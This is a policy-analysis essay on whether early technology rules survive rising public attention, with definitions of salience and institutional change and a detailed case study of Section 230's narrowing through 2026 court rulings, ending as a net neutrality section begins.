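# Whether early technology rules last once the public starts to care: the internet, biotechnology, social media, cryptocurrency and AI

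## Early rules, political salience and the ways a law can change

A small number of people usually write the first laws for a new technology. A legislator's staff, a ministry or a panel of scientists drafts a rule, a few companies and campaign groups comment on it, and most voters never hear of it. Years later, the technology may be in every home and politicians may be talking about the rule in election speeches. Only some rules survive this attention. In 1996 the US Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, in a short provision that drew little public notice. By 2020 both main candidates for president wanted it repealed. The European Community adopted its first law on the release of genetically modified organisms in 1990 and replaced it eleven years later, after many European consumers had turned against genetically modified crops.

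Governments are now writing their first rules for artificial intelligence (AI), so it has become a practical question whether early technology rules last once the public starts to care. Answering it requires clear definitions, because people can mean quite different things when they say that a law "survived" or that an issue "became political".

### When an issue becomes political

An *early framework* is the first general set of rules for a technology, made when few voters follow the subject. "Early" refers to public attention, so the technology itself may be decades old.

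*Political salience* is how much voters, parties and the press care about a subject. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper defined it as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues", and *Quiet politics* (2011), an essay on his work, starts from this definition. Most people will tell a pollster that they care about online privacy, but many of them would still rank it far below prices or health care when they vote. A poll that asks only about privacy is therefore weak evidence of its salience. Rankings of the most important issues are better evidence. Press coverage, campaign spending and the number of comments that citizens send to an agency also help, though an organized campaign can inflate the number of comments.

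*Politicization* is the move of a subject from specialists and officials into open public and party conflict. It requires both salience and opposition, and either can occur alone. In *Reacting to the politicization of trade policy*, Dür, Hamilton and De Bièvre (2023) give the response to a hurricane as a case of high salience with little opposition, since everyone cares and nearly everyone agrees that power should be restored. Their example of the reverse is autonomous weapons, which campaigners and experts were fighting over while the general public paid little attention. Some scholars use the word more broadly. In *Politicisation and Democracy*, Wiesner counts marking something as a collective matter, and so as open to debate, as politicization. A single speech could meet that definition, so it is too loose for dating when the mass public became involved.

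*Polarization* is the division of opinion along party lines. Vaccination rules show how these terms differ. For decades American states required certain shots before a child could start school. A small number of parents objected, but hardly anyone else noticed, so there was conflict without salience. In early 2020 vaccines suddenly became salient, before a coronavirus vaccine existed. The mandates of 2021 then drew organized opposition, and the issue became politicized. In the United States opinion also came to divide largely along party lines, which is polarization. Politicized issues don't always become polarized. On embryo research, for instance, British parties have usually let their members of parliament vote as they pleased.

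### Legal forms and the cost of undoing them

How easily a rule can be undone depends a good deal on its legal form. In the United States, the most durable ordinary form is the *statute*, a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Only another statute can repeal it, and most bills have long needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Courts can strike a statute down if it violates the Constitution, or interpret it so narrowly that it has little effect.

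Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, such as the Federal Communications Commission, which then writes an *agency rule*. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, responds to the important ones and issues a final version with the force of law. To undo the rule, the agency must repeat these steps and give reasons that a court will accept, which often takes a year or more. Congress can cancel a recent rule faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, with simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. The agency then may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a later statute permits it. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a new administration has less room to reinterpret an old law.

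An *executive order* is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote, and the next president can revoke it on the first day in office. Rules that agencies made because of the order remain until each is undone separately. *Agency guidance*, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its powers, is weaker still. It doesn't bind the public as a statute does, though companies often follow it to stay out of trouble. New leadership can usually withdraw it without asking for public comment.

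The European Union has two main forms of law. A *regulation* applies directly in every member state. A *directive* sets a result that each state must reach through its own national law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally has to propose either one, and then the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers must both agree. The Council today usually needs the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Repeal follows the same procedure, so even a large majority in the Parliament can't repeal a law that the Commission wants to keep. When a directive is repealed, the national laws that carry it out stay in force until national parliaments change them.

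In Britain, at the other extreme, a majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any Act of Parliament, and the House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year.

These differences affect how strong a rule's survival is as evidence. An American statute may last with little support because its opponents don't have the votes to repeal it. It is stronger evidence when an executive order outlives a change of party in the White House, or a British Act outlives several governments, because a later president or government could easily have removed the rule and chose not to.

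Two further devices affect how hard a rule is to change. *Pre-emption* means that a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules, either entirely (a ceiling) or only when those rules are weaker (a floor). A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, whereas a rule normally stays in force if they do nothing. *Lock-in* is the general term for making a rule hard to change later, on purpose or by accident.

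### Why repeal is a poor test

Repeals are easy to find and date, but a test of whether a law lasted that counts only repeals misses most of what happens to laws. The best-known argument for this comes from research on the welfare state. In the 1990s political scientists looked for repeals and large cuts, found few, and concluded that social programs were secure. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, agreed that most American programs had kept their formal rules, but argued that they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, such as unstable incomes and single parenthood. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in their *Introduction* to a volume on changing economic institutions, similarly complained that scholars in their field tended to classify every change as a minor adjustment that kept the old system going.

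Farrell (2005) explains in *Layering and Drift* that abolishing a program is very difficult in the American system because it has so many veto points, stages where somebody can block a decision. Opponents who can't repeal a law therefore look for other ways to change what it does, and three of these have standard names.

*Drift* occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world around it has changed. The simplest case is a minimum wage that is not adjusted for inflation, which loses value every year. Hacker's main example is a clause that hardly anyone noticed at first in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a law on workplace pensions and benefits that Congress passed in 1974. The clause pre-empted state regulation of health plans that employers finance themselves. It looked minor because most employers then bought coverage from insurers, which pooled the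 medical risks of many firms. Companies later saw that by financing their own plans they could escape state rules and avoid sharing risk with other firms. They rushed to do so, and the clause came to cover enormously more than it had in 1974, with no change to its text. To keep the exemption, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which turned out to be fairly easy.

Drift can therefore be a strategy as well as an accident, and it can either shrink or expand a policy's effects. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, followed four American policies and found that drift had shrunk the effects of labor and health care law while it expanded welfare and disability insurance. In all four, new groups formed to deal with the problems drift had caused. Because the old rule still constrained them, they worked around it, usually in places their opponents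 did not control.

*Layering* adds new duties or programs to an old rule that stays in force. Each addition looks modest, but enough of them can alter the old rule. Mahoney and Thelen give an example in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. Social Democrats in Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones. The conservatives hoped the private pensions would slowly draw support away from the public ones.

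In *conversion*, courts or agencies give an unchanged text a new meaning, which can strengthen or weaken the law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a commission on equal employment, but legislators deliberately kept its powers weak so that the bill would pass. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and judges read the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen describe the result as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

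Hacker's table for predicting which kind of change will occur conflicts with Mahoney and Thelen's, though both use the same terms. When a political system has many veto points and a rule leaves little discretion to those who apply it, Hacker expects drift, since opponents can neither repeal the rule nor bend it. Mahoney and Thelen expect layering. When there are many veto points but officials and judges have plenty of discretion, Hacker expects conversion, while Mahoney and Thelen expect drift, reasoning that whoever can block a repeal can often block a reinterpretation too. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Mahoney and Thelen count lax enforcement as drift, so for them a workplace safety law drifts when a president's appointees stop enforcing it vigorously. Here drift means only that a rule stays fixed while the world changes. American technology law is a reasonable place to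 test the two sets of predictions because it has many veto points.

### Five outcomes

Repeal is not an adequate measure of whether a rule lasts, because a rule can lose its main effect while its text stays on the books. *The Quest for Durability*, a study of climate policy by Jordan and Moore, reviews several definitions of durability. One is how long a law persists in its original form. Another is its political strength to resist cuts, and some scholars call a policy durable only if it grows stricter over time. A law that legislators tighten every few years is durable by the last definition but not by the first. Here, *durability* means how long a rule keeps its main effect. Calling a rule durable does not imply approval. Jordan and Moore point out that long-lived farming and transport policies have been serious obstacles to cutting carbon emissions.

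Each case below gets one of five labels.

| Outcome | The original rule | Its main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | In force, with at most small amendments | Intact |
| Kept and added to | In force, with new duties on top | Intact, inside a larger body of law |
| Narrowed in practice | In force | Smaller, through drift, conversion or both |
| Replaced | Gone, with a new general framework in its place | Ended, or carried over in part |
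| Reversed back and forth | Successive governments undo each other's versions | On and off |

The boundaries between these kinds of change are rough. British governments cut the House of Lords' powers in 1911, added appointed life members in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary ones around 2000. None of them abolished it, but Mahoney and Thelen still treat it as a case of fundamental transformation. Deciding when a rule has been replaced, rather than kept and added to, takes judgment about what the original rule was for.

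### The Collingridge dilemma

Whatever the public later thinks of early rules, the people who write them know little about the technology. The British scholar David Collingridge set out the standard version of this problem in 1980. He argued that while a technology is young, people can still steer it but can't foresee its harms well enough to know how. Once the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The car is the usual example. In 1908 nobody could have written sensible rules on leaded gasoline or urban smog, and by the time anyone could, cities and millions of jobs depended on cars.

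Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling complain that people constantly cite his dilemma but skip his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies that tolerate mistakes, and making decisions that others can correct later.

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators often did bring risks under control, more often than the dilemma alone would suggest. Even when a factory process is new, regulators already understand the danger if it comes from smoke or a known poison. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the worst case, but Parson attributes its remarkably good safety record, Chernobyl aside, to the precautions that builders and operators put into the equipment and daily routines. Risks that arise within scientific research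 have also been comparatively manageable.

Parson identifies three kinds of hard cases: dangers that work in a newly discovered way, dangers that depend on how people and societies respond, and technologies whose capabilities are broad and hard to define. Embryo research and the first gene-splicing experiments fit his easier group fairly well. Social media and AI seem to fit the harder group, so the success of a rule for laboratories in the 1970s is weaker evidence about them than it might appear.

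Rules can become hard to change, much like the technologies Collingridge wrote about. Businesses build around a legal protection as cities built around the car, so a law that was easy to amend in its first year may be very hard to amend by its twentieth.

### Two rival expectations

Theories disagree about what happens to early rules once the public starts to care. According to the first, early rules gain defenders and last. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, writing about tariffs in 1935, observed that industries which depend on a law become "the fighting legions behind the policy", while those the law hurts adapt, lose heart or go out of business. He concluded that "new policies create a new politics" (quoted in Jordan and Moore). This process, in which a rule creates groups that gain or lose from it and go on to defend or attack it, is now called *policy feedback*.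 If technology law works this way, we would expect most early frameworks to be kept, or kept and added to, and the companies that grew up under them to be their leading defenders.

A rule can also create opponents, and Jordan and Moore suspect that regulation is especially likely to do so. A pension pays identifiable people who will fight for it, whereas an emissions rule imposes costs on identifiable companies to benefit the general public, which doesn't hire lobbyists. By that reasoning, a legal protection for an industry should last longer than a duty imposed on one.

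The second expectation is that rules made while the public is indifferent will fall once it starts to care. Its best support is the finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2012) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Managers do well when an issue is technical and voters are indifferent, because expertise and quiet lobbying then count for most. When voters care, politicians have a reason to side with them. An early framework that rested on such quiet influence should therefore come under pressure soon after salience rises, and eventually be replaced, narrowed or reversed. This prediction goes somewhat beyond Culpepper's evidence. He studied the rules on corporate control in Europe and Japan, and his claim is about who shapes rules, not about whether an old rule can survive a hostile public in a system with many veto points.

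Counting the rules that survived can't settle the matter, because a rule may last even when almost no one defends it. If salience rises and the public splits along party lines, with each side wanting to replace the law with something the other side hates, the law stays because neither side can change it. This stalemate can be mistaken for evidence for the first expectation. Four questions therefore need answers for each rule: who wrote it and how publicly, when the subject became salient and by what measure, what then happened to the rule, and why. The fourth is the hardest to answer, and most of the argument depends on it.

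### The cases and their authors

The cases come from eight fields or jurisdictions: American law on website liability, net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike), social media and children, American biotechnology, genetically modified crops in the European Union, embryo research in Britain, cryptocurrency, and AI. Each had a recognizable first framework and later became, at least for a while, a subject that people outside the field argued about. Jordan and Moore warn against the common practice in this kind of research of picking policies that lasted and tracing them back to their origins. Such a study can't show how those policies differ from ones that failed, so the eight cases include rules that did not last.

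The cases are still a small and deliberate selection, and all are American, British or European. They exclude technologies that never became salient, so they can't show how often a rule that starts with little public attention never attracts more. The AI frameworks are so recent that any label on them is provisional.

Politicians helped shape several of these early frameworks from the start, so not all of them were the work of experts whom politicians later overruled. Two members of the House of Representatives wrote the website liability shield. The American framework for biotechnology came out of a White House working group that considered the industry's competitiveness as well as safety. In Britain, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the limit on embryo research. Parliament enacted it in 1990 after years of loud public argument, so that case only partly fits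 the definition of an early framework. AI also fits the definition awkwardly, because the European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, when few voters were following the subject, but the EU adopted it in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's public release.

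## Section 230: the American liability shield for websites since 1996

Congress gave websites a liability shield in 1996 through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. If someone lies about you in a Facebook comment, you can sue the person who wrote it, but you usually can't sue Facebook. The provision was a small part of a large telecommunications law, and neither Google nor Facebook existed yet.

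### Two rulings about bulletin boards

Under American libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for the libels it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop or newsstand is liable only if it knew about the libel or had reason to know. In the 1990s, judges had to decide which of the two an online service resembled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *HR 117* (2026), a staff analysis of a resolution against Section 230, describes one ruling each way. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a newsstand because it did not screen what appeared on its service. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge compared Prodigy to a newspaper because it had rules about content and advertised that it enforced them. An anonymous user had accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of securities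 fraud. The accusation was accurate, but Prodigy settled before a court convicted the firm's founder.

A company that read both rulings would conclude that the safest policy was to remove nothing. Chris Cox, a Republican congressman from California who used both services, read about the Prodigy case in the news and thought this was absurd. As Cox (2020) tells it, he and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, had recently agreed over lunch to look for new problems on which neither party had a fixed position yet, and this was one.

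In the Senate, meanwhile, James Exon, a Democrat from Nebraska, wanted to make it a crime to put "indecent" material online where minors could see it, and he showed colleagues a blue binder of pictures printed from the web. His amendment passed 84 to 16 in June 1995, on live television. Cox and Wyden offered their bill in the House as an alternative, and it passed 420 to 4 in August, with nobody speaking against it. Negotiators from the two chambers kept both measures because senators did not want to explain reversing their vote on pornography. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency provisions in 1997, but the Cox-Wyden text survived under the name of Exon's measure, the Communications Decency Act.

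In 1995 the public was already paying a lot of attention to online pornography but little to the liability shield. Eric Goldman (2026) recalls in *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* that even the internet industry did not celebrate the shield, because its executives were too worried about going to prison under the criminal provisions.

Cox and the law professor Goldman disagree about whether the industry helped to write Section 230. Cox says that no company or lobbyist contacted him, and that he and Wyden heard nothing from the leading services of the day. Goldman says that America Online (AOL), then a large provider of internet access, played a key role, and notes that odd terms in the statute, such as "information content provider", match AOL's own jargon. This is decent evidence of AOL's involvement, since congressmen are unlikely to have chosen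 the same phrases by chance. Cox could still be right about his own dealings, because the wording could have come through staff or other members. In either case, the industry was small and had little presence in Washington, so Section 230 is a poor example of big technology companies using their money to get a rule they wanted.

### What the two immunities cover

The first immunity covers material that a website leaves up. Courts usually apply it by checking three conditions. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which includes practically any website or app. The lawsuit must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the material. And someone else must have supplied the material. If all three hold, the claim fails.

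Most later disputes are about the last two conditions. A website that helps to create illegal content counts as one of its creators and loses protection for it. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this rule to Roommates.com, whose questions to users had contributed to discriminatory housing listings. A lawsuit over a promise a website broke or a dangerous product it sold may not treat the website as a publisher.

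The second immunity covers material that a website takes down. A company may in good faith remove anything it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even when the Constitution would stop the government from banning it. Congress wrote this part in direct response to the Prodigy ruling.

Section 230 also pre-empts any state liability that conflicts with it. It has never shielded websites from federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. A website that hosts pirated films, for instance, has to rely for protection on a separate 1998 statute, which requires it to take down infringing copies when the owner complains.

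### How *Zeran* made the shield broad

The text says that a website is not a "publisher", but a newsstand isn't a publisher either, and it is liable once it knows about a libel. The text left open whether websites still had that lesser duty.

In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states ruled that Section 230 protects a service from liability for a user's post even after someone has complained about it. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user had posted advertisements for merchandise with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and named Kenneth Zeran, a businessman who had nothing to do with them, as the seller. Zeran received many angry calls and death threats. He reported the posts to AOL repeatedly, then sued the company for being too slow to remove them. The judges reasoned that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section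 230 rules out both. They also argued that if a complaint were enough to make a service liable, the service would face an "impossible burden" of investigating every complaint or, more likely, would delete whatever anyone complained about.

Other courts followed. By 2008 Section 230 had blocked a suit against MySpace by a 13-year-old girl who had opened an adult account and then met a man who assaulted her. In 2018 it blocked a suit against the dating app Grindr by a man whose former boyfriend had set up fake profiles that sent hundreds of strangers to his home and workplace. The man had begged Grindr to remove the profiles. According to Goldman, courts have now cited Section 230 in more than 1,700 cases.

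The reading of the statute in *Zeran* is still disputed. The law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, whom the California Assembly Committee quotes at length, argue that courts extended the shield well beyond the statute's words and purpose. Cox agrees that some courts protected websites that seemed complicit in crimes, but he defends the core rule because no company could check everything its users write. *Zeran* looks like an early case of conversion, or at least of judges choosing the widest of several possible meanings. The broad reading is still the sensible baseline for judging durability, because the ruling came less than two years after the law, the industry had been unsure what the section meant, and companies built their businesses on that reading.

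The shield then grew further through drift. The same words that protected bulletin boards with a few million users came to protect companies with billions, much as the pension clause in Hacker's example grew. Goldman thinks much of the benefit is procedural. Judges can dismiss weak cases before lawyers spend years exchanging documents, and many people never sue because they expect dismissal. Critics object that when a case ends before the plaintiff can demand documents, the public doesn't learn what the company knew.

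### When people noticed, and what they disliked

Section 230 first drew wide attention through Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried ads for trafficked children. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston held that the section protected Backpage from a lawsuit by three victims, and the case drew intense press coverage. By 2019 state attorneys general were asking Congress to narrow the law. It became an issue in the 2020 presidential campaign. In January Joe Biden called for revoking it, and in May Donald Trump signed an executive order asking for a narrower reading. That December, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto.

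The law itself therefore became politically salient in about 2020, though even then few people would have ranked a liability rule above the pandemic or the economy. Far more voters probably care about the harm that social media does to children. The American Bazaar reported that lawyers' advertisements seeking new plaintiffs surged on television and radio after two verdicts against Meta in March 2026.

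The parties attacked the law for opposite reasons. Critics on the left complained that Facebook left up too much harmful content, such as Russian disinformation, and critics on the right complained that it removed too much. These complaints correspond fairly closely to the two immunities. A Democrat who wants more removal would weaken the protection for leaving posts up, and a Republican who wants less would weaken the protection for taking them down. Each change would make the other side's problem worse. For example, a company that fears lawsuits over its users' posts will delete more of them.

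### What Congress changed

Congress could still act on narrower subjects where the parties agreed. In 2018 it passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), with only 27 votes against it across both chambers. FOSTA removes the shield for certain federal civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and makes it a federal crime to run a website in order to promote prostitution.

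FOSTA's record is poor. Federal agents seized Backpage five days before Trump signed the law, so they evidently didn't need it. Cox argues that victims didn't need it either. The plaintiffs in the 2016 case had chosen not to argue that Backpage helped to write the ads, and when new plaintiffs did argue this in 2018, a court let the case go ahead under the old text of Section 230. Cox is defending his own law, Section 230, but the sequence of rulings supports him. Victims who have since tried to use FOSTA have often failed, because they must show that the website actually knew about the trafficking. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a suit against Omegle, which paired strangers for video chats and had connected an 11-year-old girl with a man who extorted nude images from her. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found only one prosecution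 under the new crime by March 2021. Websites, however, reacted at once. Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote, though most of the ads had nothing to do with trafficking. FOSTA seems to have changed what cautious companies were willing to host more than it helped victims in court.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 instead requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid complaint. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement, and victims gain no new right to sue the platform. The act is a pure example of layering because it leaves the text of Section 230 alone but, in Goldman's view, apparently overrides it for these images. Zeran had asked for a duty to respond to complaints in 1997, and the act creates one for this kind of content.

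Proposals broader than FOSTA all failed. *Social Links* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison & Foerster, lists several earlier proposals, including bills to remove the shield for child abuse material, to remove it for paid content and to make it depend on how companies moderate. Of those listed, only FOSTA became law.

### Did the disagreement protect the law?

Until about 2024, the disagreement explains the pattern fairly well. Proposals passed when both parties disliked the same content and failed otherwise. Trump's attempt to bypass Congress by executive order also failed. His administration asked the Federal Communications Commission to reinterpret the section, but the commission never issued a rule, and Biden revoked the order in 2021.

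On December 17, 2025, Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would repeal the whole section two years after enactment. Its sponsors, five Republicans and five Democrats, gave the same reason. In statements from the Office of Senator Lindsey Graham (2025), both men spoke of people who had been harmed by platforms and could not get into court, and Durbin spoke mainly of children. A day earlier, Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, had introduced a House bill with a similar name. *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, 2025) gives the older conservative reason, presenting the bill as a way to curb "censorship". Her bill would end the section after December 31, 2026, and it still had no cosponsors in April, according to *H.R. 6746*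 (LegisLetter, 2026).

A sunset bill would end Section 230 after two years if the parties couldn't agree on a replacement. It is a clever response to a stalemate because legislators with opposite complaints about the law can vote for the same bill and postpone their argument. Durbin says the deadline would force technology companies to negotiate. It might, but Congress would also have just two years to reach an agreement, after failing to reach one in six years.

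Supporters of repeal point out that a shop or hotel can be sued for ignoring an obvious danger to its customers, which makes it more careful. Franks argues that Section 230 removes this incentive even when a company could easily prevent the harm, leaving victims to bear the losses, and that it keeps courts from working out what reasonable care online would be. Opponents answer that websites, unlike shops, can receive millions of posts from strangers every hour. They expect that companies without the shield would delete lawful speech or stop hosting users' posts, and that small websites would suffer most because they can't afford to defend even a lawsuit they would win. Craigslist's reaction to FOSTA supports the prediction about deletion, but it is weaker evidence about repeal, because FOSTA created a new crime. Repeal would instead bring back the common law of the 1990s, and nobody knows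 whether today's judges would follow CompuServe or Prodigy.

Goldman, who opposes repeal, expects that it would pass "by overwhelming margins" if either chamber held a vote. He says that no politically powerful group still defends the law in public. Some evidence for this comes from California, where Google and Meta have their headquarters. In June 2026, an Assembly committee there considered a resolution urging Congress to pass the Graham-Durbin bill, and no one registered opposition. Such resolutions have no legal force, however, so the companies may not have bothered to oppose it. Legislators also find it easy to vote for a bill they expect to die later. Goldman's forecast is therefore plausible for a symbolic vote but less certain for one that would end the shield.

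No such vote has taken place. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the law in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court*, 2026). In July the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed the Graham-Durbin bill as in committee (*Sunset Section 230 Act*), and there is no sign that it has moved since. By mid-November Durbin, who retires in January, was hoping to pass a narrower measure, attached to the defense bill, that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). The sunset bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first, which in December 2026 looks very unlikely.

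Party disagreement probably protected Section 230 from general reform for several years, but it can't fully explain the law's survival now that ten senators from both parties agree on repeal. Inertia also explains a good deal of it. A bill needs a committee chair to move it and a leader to schedule a vote, and legislators who want to help children online have other bills to spend that time on.

### Judges and the design of products

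While Congress did not act, courts narrowed the shield, mainly by treating the wrong as something the company did rather than something a user said.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to the girl. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware let the case continue. The Supreme Court had recently suggested that platforms engage in their own constitutionally protected speech when they select and arrange posts. The appeals court concluded from this that recommendations are the platform's own speech and therefore not information from "another" provider. Goldman says this amounts to a repeal of Section 230 in those states, since nearly every website arranges what it shows. A federal appeals court in New York had reached the opposite conclusion in 2019,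 when it protected Facebook in a case about recommended terrorist content.

Claims about product design do not depend on who is speaking. They go back at least to *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which was brought by the parents of two teenage boys who died in a high-speed car crash. The parents blamed a Snapchat feature that let users display their speed. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because it would have been the same if users had posted nothing. The man who sued Grindr had also called the app a defective product, but he lost because his injury came from the fake profiles, which another user had written.

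Lawyers then applied the design argument to whole social networks. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and that both had made her compulsive, anxious and depressed. Her lawyers attacked infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters rather than individual posts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% and Google the rest, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were.

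Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that Kaley was addicted to what other people had posted and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some merit, since an endless feed with nothing in it would not hold a child's attention. But a casino's lighting and free drinks wouldn't hold anyone without the games either, and a jury can still consider what the lighting adds. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. The American Bazaar reported that she had repeatedly told jurors to disregard content, and that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of what Kaley saw there. Google says it will appeal, and Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling. More than 3,300 similar suits were then pending in California's state courts and about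 2,400 in federal court.

Other courts moved in the same direction. Massachusetts's highest court let a design case against Meta proceed on April 10, according to Mondaq's *In Massachusetts Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. In August the Ninth Circuit ruled in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, published by FindLaw, that Meta and TikTok had to wait until the end of the case to appeal a trial judge's refusal to dismiss claims against them. The panel held that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not give a company the right to avoid being sued.

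The technology writer Mike Masnick argued in *section 230*, his series with Beadon, that this removes the most valuable part of the law, because years of litigation may bankrupt a website even if it eventually wins. He also cited an objection by Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230. The final text provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under conflicting state laws, and Kosseff says negotiators added those words specifically to stop lawsuits. The judges thought the words were probably redundant. Kosseff's account of the drafting seems more natural, but Masnick overstates the damage. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start, and the judge in this case had used Section 230 to bar claims about several design features. Companies have lost a quick way to correct a judge who wrongly lets a case continue.

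That loss can be expensive. Sixteen days after the ruling, Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). The deal settled claims by 47 states and ended a trial already under way in Oakland. A settlement creates no precedent, and Section 230 was only one of the things Meta had to weigh, since some of the states' claims concerned deception. Still, it is hard to imagine Meta agreeing to pay this much when judges were dismissing nearly every such case at the outset.

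### Outcome: narrowed in practice

The right label for Section 230 is *narrowed in practice* rather than "kept and added to." It is still in force, and it still does most of what Cox and Wyden intended for an ordinary post. On March 24, 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a federal judge in California used it to block claims against Meta over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. After *Zeran*, the rule's main effect was to let companies expect a fast dismissal when someone blamed them for harm connected with their users' posts. But large platforms can no longer expect this when the plaintiff is a child and the complaint is about design.

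FOSTA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act account for a fairly small part of the narrowing. Most of it came through conversion in the courts, as Hacker's table predicts here. Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts drift, but drift had made the shield larger. The politics of children and social media may have influenced the judges, though this is hard to prove, and the design argument had already succeeded in *Lemmon* in 2021.

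The Supreme Court could still reverse the trend. It has passed up several chances to decide how far Section 230 reaches, including one in 2023. In August 2026 Meta asked it to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general sue over addictive design, as MediaPost reported in *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). A broad decision for Meta would restore much of the old shield without a vote in Congress.

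## Net neutrality: an American agency rule made and unmade since 2005

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike. Under a net neutrality rule, Comcast may not block Netflix, slow it down or sell it faster delivery than its rivals get. Supporters worry that a provider with its own television business has a motive to do these things. Providers answer that they must manage crowded networks and that strict regulation discourages them from building new ones.

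Congress has never passed a net neutrality statute, although it did pass one for websites, Section 230. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has instead relied on definitions that Congress wrote in 1996, when most internet users dialed in by telephone. Since 2010 it has adopted binding rules three times. Courts struck down most of the first set and all of the third, and the FCC repealed the second.

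### Two definitions from 1996

A *telecommunications service* transmits information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content", as a telephone line does. An *information service* offers the capability to store, retrieve or otherwise handle information over such a line. A company that sells a telecommunications service is a common carrier, like a railroad, so it must charge reasonable rates and may not discriminate unfairly among its customers. The FCC has much less power over information services. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that bans on blocking and discrimination amount to common-carrier duties, so the FCC can impose them on broadband providers only if it first classifies broadband as a telecommunications service.

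Broadband fits both definitions to some extent. The FCC argued in 2024 that customers see their provider as a conduit, since Comcast only carries the film that Netflix supplies. Three judges on the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). They reasoned that a provider offers an information service if it gives customers the capability to retrieve information, as a connection to Netflix's servers does. The FCC objected that telephone companies would then offer information services too, because callers can retrieve voicemail. The judges answered that an ordinary phone call carries speech the caller creates, whereas a web user fetches data that somebody has stored.

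People's politics don't always predict which reading of the law they prefer. In *Brand X* (2005), a Supreme Court majority let the FCC classify cable broadband as purely an information service. Justice Antonin Scalia, a conservative, dissented, comparing the cable company to a pizzeria that delivers pizzas but claims not to offer delivery. All nine justices accepted that internet access includes an information service, but they disagreed about whether the company was also offering transmission.

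### From unanimous principles to party-line votes

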